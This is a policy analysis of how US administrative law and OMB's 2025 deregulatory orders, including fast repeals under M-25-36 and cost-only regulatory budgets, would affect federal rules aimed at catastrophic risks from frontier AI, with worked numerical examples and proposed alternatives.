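The administration argues that because the president has a constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, an agency should not keep applying a rule it knows exceeds its statute. But the administration's instructions go further than the Court did in Loper Bright, where the majority said it was not calling into question earlier cases that had upheld particular agency actions under Chevron. Clark tells agencies to pay special attention to rules they could defend only under Chevron, and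 he makes no exception for rules that courts have already upheld.

Justice Elena Kagan raised the most relevant concern in her Loper Bright dissent, arguing that judges would now decide questions Congress had left to experts, including limits on AI development. Her argument is strong where technical facts determine whether a rule makes sense, such as which tests can detect a dangerous capability. It is weaker where an agency claims a power Congress never considered, as Commerce would if it used the Defense Production Act to delay releases.

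### Repealing a rule faster than making one

A frontier AI rule that survived review and litigation could still be repealed quickly under a new administration. OMB's memorandum M-25-36, issued on October 21, 2025, sets a presumptive limit of 28 days for OIRA's review of a repeal that relies on a factual record. The limit is 14 days if the agency considers the old rule "facially unlawful", or unlawful as written. The usual 90-day limit still applies to new rules.

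The table shows how long the waiting periods for the reporting-only rule could last if OIRA used its full time limit for each review and the agency took comments for 30 days. It leaves out the months or years an agency would need to draft the rule and answer comments. Many of OIRA's ordinary 90-day reviews finish sooner and some run over, according to Clark's April guidance.

| Step | Issue the rule | Repeal it after public comment | Repeal it as facially unlawful, without comment |
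|---|---|---|---|
| OIRA reviews the proposal | Up to 90 days | Up to 28 days | No proposal |
| Public comments | 30 days | 30 days | None |
| OIRA reviews the final version | Up to 90 days | Up to 28 days | Up to 14 days |
| Rule or repeal takes effect | After 30 days | At once | At once |
| Total if OIRA uses its full time | 240 days | 86 days | 14 days |

A repeal can take effect immediately because the Administrative Procedure Act waives the usual 30-day wait for rules that relieve a restriction. But another statute normally requires a 60-day wait for rules, including repeals, with an economic effect of $100 million or more a year, unless the agency claims good cause. OIRA may also take longer than the 14-day limit to review a repeal that is technically complex, deregulates an entire sector or is likely to attract serious litigation. The repeal of a frontier AI rule could meet any of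 those descriptions, so an administration could not count on a 14-day review.

The fastest route depends on the good cause exception to public comment. OIRA argues that an agency has no power to keep an unlawful rule, so public comment couldn't change the outcome and is "unnecessary". The agency must believe that the old rule is unlawful and that this position has a reasonably good chance of succeeding in court, but it doesn't need a court ruling against the rule.

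Suppose Commerce issued the reporting rule in 2027 under the Defense Production Act, and a new administration in 2029 decided that the act did not cover commercial AI models. Commerce could send OIRA a short repeal notice explaining its interpretation, and developers might stop reporting two weeks later. Anyone who wanted the rule back would have to sue, prove standing, and persuade a judge either that Commerce had misread the act or that it should have taken comments first, and the government would receive no reports in the meantime.

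OIRA also encourages agencies to skip some consultations. Agencies may presume that a repeal does not require consulting state governments under an older executive order. This could matter if a federal AI rule had overridden state laws, because repealing it might bring those laws back into force or leave their status in doubt.

Some of the arguments that M-25-36 recommends for repeals would be easy to use against a safety rule for rare disasters. An agency may reason that a rule with few or no violations in its enforcement records was probably unnecessary from the start. For a frontier AI rule, a clean record could equally mean that developers were complying and the rule was working. The memorandum also lists faster AI innovation as an example of a wider benefit of deregulating the energy sector. It does advise agencies to include a thorough cost-benefit analysis where they can, even when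 their main argument is legal, to help defend a repeal in court.

The administration justifies the shorter reviews by arguing that procedure has made rulemaking too slow, a problem scholars call "ossification". OIRA argues that this can be worse for repeals than for new rules, since a court may force a rule into effect after the officials in charge have rejected it. That concern has some basis, because a president who campaigned against a rule may need most of a term to remove it. But slow procedures also delay new safety rules, and M-25-36 speeds up only repeals.

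OIRA acknowledges that courts apply the same basic standard of review to repeals as to new rules, and skipping public comment is legally risky. Under Loper Bright, judges have the final say on what statutes mean, so an agency that believes a rule is unlawful may be wrong, and comments are one way to find that out. Courts could strike down a hasty repeal of an AI rule, as they did many repeals in Trump's first term, but the rule would not be in effect in the meantime.

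### What would bind hardest without the 2025 order

If a president revoked the 2025 order, the ten-repeal requirement and the cost allowances would end, but the other changes would mostly remain. The 2003 edition of Circular A-4 would stay in use until OMB replaced it.

The demand for clear legal authority would be the strongest constraint. A president could also revoke Executive Order 14219, but courts would still apply Loper Bright and the major questions doctrine. Only Congress can really solve the problem for the audit and release-delay rules, by passing a statute that names the subject and gives an agency power over it. The reporting rule has a better legal basis, so White House control might be the greater obstacle there.

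I would otherwise rank that control, through OIRA review and the power to dismiss commissioners, in second place. 

That control stops a rule only when the White House opposes it, but it removes the main way to issue a rule without the president's support. Revoking Executive Order 14215 would free the commissions from OIRA's review, but the president could still fire their members for issuing a rule he disliked.

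Fast repeal comes third. It can't prevent a frontier AI rule, but it makes one less durable. A developer has less reason to rebuild its data centers to meet a security requirement if it expects the next administration to remove that requirement within three months. Congress could protect the requirement by writing it into a statute, which no agency can repeal.

Of these changes, the return to the 2003 edition of Circular A-4 would constrain the rule least. An agency worried about a disaster in the next few years could still argue for the rule using a break-even analysis and the 3 percent discount rate, and could report harm abroad alongside the main totals. The 2003 edition would be a serious obstacle mainly for a rule whose benefits were decades away or went mostly to people in other countries.

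## Does a budget that counts only costs make sense for rare catastrophes?

Since the late 1970s, economists and lawyers have argued about whether a regulatory budget should ignore the benefits of rules. They were mostly thinking of pollution and product safety, where a rule's effects appear in hospital and accident statistics. The conclusions below about disasters that have never happened are inferences from that debate.

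### The case for capping costs

If Congress wants government inspectors to test a product, it has to appropriate the money, and the amount appears in the federal budget. An agency can instead order companies to run the same tests, in which case customers and shareholders pay and nobody votes on the total. Rosen and Callanan liken regulation to deficit spending because both can obscure or defer the true cost of government action. Dudley (2015), who ran OIRA under President George W. Bush, presented a regulatory budget to senators as a remedy for agencies' tendency to treat private resources as a "free good".

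In 1978 the economist Robert Crandall proposed limiting the costs an agency could impose each year and letting its officials get the most benefit they could within that limit. Christopher DeMuth, who later ran OIRA under Reagan, developed the idea in a 1980 article. He conceded that if regulation did nothing but correct market failures, capping its costs would only make the economy less efficient. But he thought that agencies with a single mission give it too much weight and, because they fear "a conspicuous disaster" above all, might demand a 95 percent cut in a risk when a 90 percent cut would cost half as much.

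A benefit-cost test may not stop an agency from issuing rules that cost more than they are worth, because the agency estimates the benefits itself. Crews (2026), of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* that the government's own numbers "tend to downplay costs and exaggerate benefits". A cap on total costs limits the damage from such exaggeration. Suppose an agency has three possible rules, each costing $100 million a year, with true annual benefits of $300 million, $150 million and $80 million, and it doubles every benefit estimate. All three now pass the benefit-cost test, including the one whose costs exceed its true benefits. Under a cap of $200 million a year, the agency can issue only two rules, and it picks the best two because doubling every estimate doesn't change their order.

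DeMuth (2020), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis vs. Regulatory Budgeting*, takes this argument from the legal scholar Yair Listokin, who compares decisions made under a general standard with those made under a numerical limit. DeMuth also hopes a cap would make agencies check whether their old rules still work, since removing a bad one would make room for something better.

Defenders also worry about the accumulation of rules, which Dudley argues threatens growth despite efforts to ensure that each new rule provides net benefits. The Council of Economic Advisers cites a study of 22 sectors which found that the growth of federal regulation between 1980 and 2012 slowed those sectors' growth by 0.8 percent a year. That is a large effect, but economic output includes little of the value of preventing illnesses and disasters.

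*Regulatory Budgeting*, a skeptical paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, warns that some of the promised advantages of a regulatory budget are incompatible. For example, if Congress set priorities line by line, as it does in much of the spending budget, agencies could not rank their own rules.

### What a cap can destroy

The 2025 order makes it harder to adopt rules whose benefits exceed their costs, and it doesn't direct agencies to repeal rules whose costs exceed their benefits. The law professors Caroline Cecot and Michael Livermore make this central objection in The Regulatory Review's *Escalating Flawed Deregulatory Math* (2025).

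Suppose an agency issues a new rule that costs $200 million a year and prevents $1 billion in harm, and offsets the cost by repealing an old rule that also costs $200 million. If the old rule prevented only $50 million in harm, the public gains $950 million a year from the exchange. If it prevented $1.5 billion, the public loses $500 million a year. Under the order, the net cost is zero in both cases.

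Cecot and Livermore also doubt that the order is a good way to cut burdens, because it doesn't tell agencies to start with the most burdensome rules. This is a fair criticism of the ten-repeal requirement, which an agency can meet with trivial deletions, but less fair to the cost allowance, which gives an agency a reason to look for expensive rules.

The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favors stronger regulation, argues that capping total regulation makes sense only if there is an ideal maximum, and that there is none because new industries, including AI, keep finding new ways to do harm. DeMuth's 1980 article offers an answer, since under his proposal the president and Congress would consider benefits when they set each agency's budget, so a new danger could justify a larger budget.

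The 2025 order doesn't require an equivalent comparison, although the OMB director could raise an agency's allowance because its planned rules would do a lot of good. Much of the disagreement between DeMuth and the critics is therefore about who sets the cap and on what grounds.

The administration says it counts only costs because economists disagree about how to measure benefits. The Council of Economic Advisers gave this explanation in 2025, when it estimated that repealing all of Biden's rules could add 0.29 percentage points a year to economic growth. The estimate assumes that the rules have no market benefits. In a footnote, the Council admits that this assumption is "certainly violated in practice" and says it was needed to calculate an upper bound. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) repeats the estimate and the admission. Calculating an upper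 bound is legitimate, but a yearly limit on new rules has to work for rules whose benefits are well above zero.

### The same score for a useful rule and a useless one

Suppose a rule costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by 0.1 percentage points (1 in 1,000). Its expected benefit is $1 billion a year, $800 million more than it costs. By the break-even calculation in the previous section, a cut of 0.02 percentage points (1 in 5,000) would cover the cost.

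| Cut in the yearly chance of disaster | Expected benefit per year | Benefit minus cost | Yearly cost to offset under the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $1 billion | +$800 million | $200 million |
| 0.02 points | $200 million | $0 | $200 million |
| 0.01 points | $100 million | −$100 million | $200 million |
| None | $0 | −$200 million | $200 million |

The last column, which leaves out the adjustment for starting dates, is the same in every row. An agency would need ten deregulatory actions and the same savings whether its rule does nothing or is worth five times its cost. If the search for offsets delayed the useful rule by a year, the public would lose $800 million in expected value.

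Defenders can reply that Executive Order 12866 is still in force, so an agency could not justify the rules in the bottom two rows. DeMuth argued in 1980 that combining a cap with a benefit-cost test would, in theory, restrain overreaching agencies better than either alone.

This reply works for a plainly useless rule, but a useful rule still needs its full offsets after passing the test.

The test is also weak for rare catastrophes, which counts in favor of a cap. An official can pass it by claiming that the rule cuts the risk by more than 0.02 points, and nobody has data that would prove the claim wrong. A cap at least limits how much an agency can spend based on such claims. But a cost-only cap applies equally to good and bad claims, so the outcome still depends on the agency's judgment.

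The benefit test also protects the public less reliably when agencies repeal rules. In *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, published in *Regulation*, Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) point out that the administration has dropped its analysis requirements for repealing rules it considers unlawful as written. They also write that the 2025 order "effectively replaces" the benefit-cost test with a comparison of costs and savings. That is too strong as a description of the formal requirements, because Clark's memorandum tells agencies to meet both.

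In a January 2026 rule on nitrogen oxide emissions from gas turbines, the EPA declined to put a dollar value on the health benefits because it considered the estimates too uncertain. It had routinely calculated such values for 30 years. If decades of air pollution research can't support a dollar figure, an agency applying the same standard would hardly accept an estimate of the benefits of preventing a disaster that has never happened.

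### Why rare catastrophes fare worst

If a safety rule cuts yearly injuries from 1,000 to 900, the drop will probably show up in the data within a few years, because the number would normally vary by only about 30 from year to year. A rule against a rare catastrophe could work perfectly for decades without the data showing any effect.

Suppose the rule cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent if it works and has no effect otherwise. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then about 99 percent if the rule works and 98 percent if it doesn't. An official who started with even odds that the rule worked would be only slightly more than 50 percent confident after ten years without one. Reaching 90 percent confidence would take about 2,200 years without a disaster. Even a disaster would lower the official's confidence only from one half to one third.

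The costs appear much sooner. Companies hire auditors in the first year and can show the invoices to OIRA and Congress. Cost estimates made in advance are less reliable. White, an economist at New York University, noted in *Truth in Regulatory Budgeting* (1980) that regulators and the companies they regulate often disagreed about costs by a factor of five or ten. He expected a budget to make this worse, because an agency could fit more rules under its cap by understating what they cost. If the rule in the example cost $1 billion a year instead of $200 million, it would only break even. But experience tends to correct cost estimates, while it hardly helps with estimates of tiny probabilities.

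To discourage agencies from understating costs, White proposed letting companies break a standard if they paid a fee equal to the agency's estimate of the cost of complying. An agency that understated the cost would set the fee too low, making it cheap for companies to avoid complying. This might work for factory emissions, where a little extra pollution does a little extra harm. But it would be dangerous for a rule against catastrophes, because one company that paid the fee instead of securing its systems could cause the disaster the rule was meant to prevent.

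The rule is also an attractive target for repeal because its costs are visible and its benefits are invisible. An agency that removed it could claim savings of $200 million a year, with a 98 percent chance that no catastrophe would occur in the next ten years. The officials would almost certainly look right, even though the repeal had cost the public $800 million a year in expected value.

DeMuth's remark about conspicuous disasters suggests the opposite bias. If regulators fear blame for a disaster more than anything else, they will already spend too much on preventing one, and a cap is the right correction. This is plausible after an accident, or for a danger the public already associates with a particular agency, but less so before the first disaster, when companies complain about costs and few people expect the agency to act.

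DeMuth also thought that regulators favor policies that benefit "identifiable cohesive groups" and spread the costs thinly across everyone else. Under a frontier AI rule, a few companies would instead bear most of the cost, while the whole population would face a slightly smaller risk and most people would never know they had benefited. DeMuth's argument for a counterweight would then favor helping the rule instead of capping it.

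Listokin's theory is another reason for doubt. As DeMuth describes it in his 2020 commentary, a cap tends to do better than a standard when an agency has many options of similar quality, the cap-setter knows roughly how many are good, and the agency is biased. Pollution control fits this quite well, because the EPA can choose among many controls of varying strictness. With AI catastrophes, the agency may well be biased, but there are few serious proposals for preventing them, the value of those proposals could be anywhere from nothing to many times their cost, and OMB has little basis for saying how much good regulation is available.

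### Can waivers solve the problem?

Defenders can answer that the White House may exempt a valuable rule. American Action Forum calls budgets "inherently flexible" and thinks a regulatory budget would differ little from a spending budget. DeMuth's 1980 article also allows flexibility. If the Food and Drug Administration discovered that a common additive caused cancer, and the law required a ban that cost more than the agency had left in its budget, the agency could ask for more or borrow from next year's budget.

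In that example, the agency already has strong evidence of danger when it asks for help. But a rule against an unprecedented disaster is most valuable while the danger is still easy to doubt. Almost any president would grant the waiver after the disaster, though by then the trillion dollars would already be lost.

The waiver also depends on persuading the OMB director or one of two White House aides. The Center for Progressive Reform questions who is likely to win such exemptions. AI companies could lobby against a waiver, while the people the rule would protect are too numerous, and each too little affected, to organize.

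Exemptions can also become too easy to get. DeMuth warned that if agencies expected extra room whenever a controversy became heated, the budget would "lose its bite". An administration could avoid both problems by publishing in advance which kinds of rules qualify for an exemption, such as those aimed at losses above $100 billion. The 2025 order has no such criterion.

### Does a cap with plenty of room do any harm?

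The most practical defense of a cost-only budget is that the cap currently has a lot of slack. If the example rule started in 2027, it would use only about 1 percent of the savings that agencies reported for fiscal 2025, so those savings could cover many such rules without agencies giving up anything useful. The arithmetic supports this for the government as a whole, but the slack is little help to an agency such as Commerce that has no savings of its own.

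The slack is a problem for the defenders' argument. Much of it comes from a few very large repeals and, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center found, from deleting obsolete provisions. An agency that can offset a new rule with these savings doesn't have to rank its proposals or reconsider an old rule that still matters. A cap loose enough to allow a good catastrophe rule is therefore too loose to impose the discipline that DeMuth and Dudley want. If OMB tightened the allowances enough to impose that discipline, the cap could block the good rule.

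### Alternatives to a cost-only cap

OMB could apply the cap to a rule's cost minus its benefits. The example rule would then count as a saving of $800 million a year and need no offsets, while a rule with the same cost and no benefits would still need $200 million in savings.

Agencies already subtract some savings from a rule's cost. In its 2024 vehicle emission rule, the EPA subtracted $340 billion in repair and maintenance savings, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. The Council also says that savings such as lower fuel bills should be subtracted when calculating the net savings from a repeal. DeMuth's 2020 commentary describes a borderline case, a federal food-labeling rule that replaced a costlier one in Vermont. The Agriculture Department could reasonably have treated the saving as either a benefit or a reduction in cost.

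But a cap on net costs depends on the benefit estimates that defenders of a budget distrust, and this problem is worst for catastrophes. An agency that raised its claimed risk reduction from 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points would gain another $1 billion a year in credit, which it could use for rules whose costs exceed their benefits. OMB could prevent this by letting a rule's benefits offset its own costs but not those of other rules. The result would be close to the ordinary benefit-cost test, with a cap only on the rules that fail it. That would protect good rules but remove most of the restraint on agencies that exaggerate benefits.

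Any version would need a more independent source of estimates. Fraas and colleagues suggest that Congress authorize a body such as the Congressional Budget Office to estimate the effects of major rules, including repeals. Its staff would be no better than an agency at observing the probability of an unprecedented disaster, but they would have less reason to choose a convenient number.

*Incorporating Prospective and Retrospective Review into a Regulatory Budget* (2018) proposes "legislative impact accounting", in which Congress would receive estimates of a rule's effects before and after it takes effect. American Action Forum attributes the approach to Patrick McLaughlin and Jason Fichtner of the Mercatus Center. The estimates would cover all social costs and benefits, so the method addresses the accumulation of rules without treating their benefits as zero. DeMuth wanted a similar comparison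 of actual and predicted costs about every five years.

The review of a catastrophe rule could check what companies actually spent, whether audits had found serious weaknesses, and whether companies had fixed them. It could not rely on the absence of disasters. Actual spending matters because a rule that turned out to cost $100 million a year would break even with a risk reduction of only 0.01 points. If five years of audits found nothing that the companies had not already found, officials would have a good reason to weaken or end the requirement. Periodic review would improve any of the other options, but it would not limit total costs, and it could not help a rule that was never issued.

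OMB could set aside a separate, fixed allowance, say $200 million a year, for rules that guard against very large but unlikely losses. These rules would compete with one another, not with rules whose benefits are easier to prove.

Suppose officials estimate that one such rule would cut the risk by 0.1 points for $200 million a year, and that another would cut it by 0.02 points for $100 million. Both pass the benefit test, but the first costs $20 million per hundredth of a point and the second $50 million, so the agency would choose the first. If officials had overstated both effects fivefold, the first rule would still break even, while the second would return $40 million for its $100 million. The allowance therefore keeps the main advantage of a cap, at least when the errors are similar for all the candidates.

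This is the best of the alternatives for a frontier AI rule, but it has two weaknesses. Agencies would try to relabel ordinary rules as protection against catastrophe, so OMB would need a strict definition of the losses that qualify. If there were only one serious proposal, the size of the allowance would decide whether it went ahead, because there would be no other rule to rank it against.

The OMB director could probably create such an allowance without a new executive order, by exempting the category from the 2025 order and setting a separate limit in guidance. A later director could abolish it just as easily. Congress could make it last by putting the amount and the definition in a statute, as DeMuth's original design would have done for every agency's budget.
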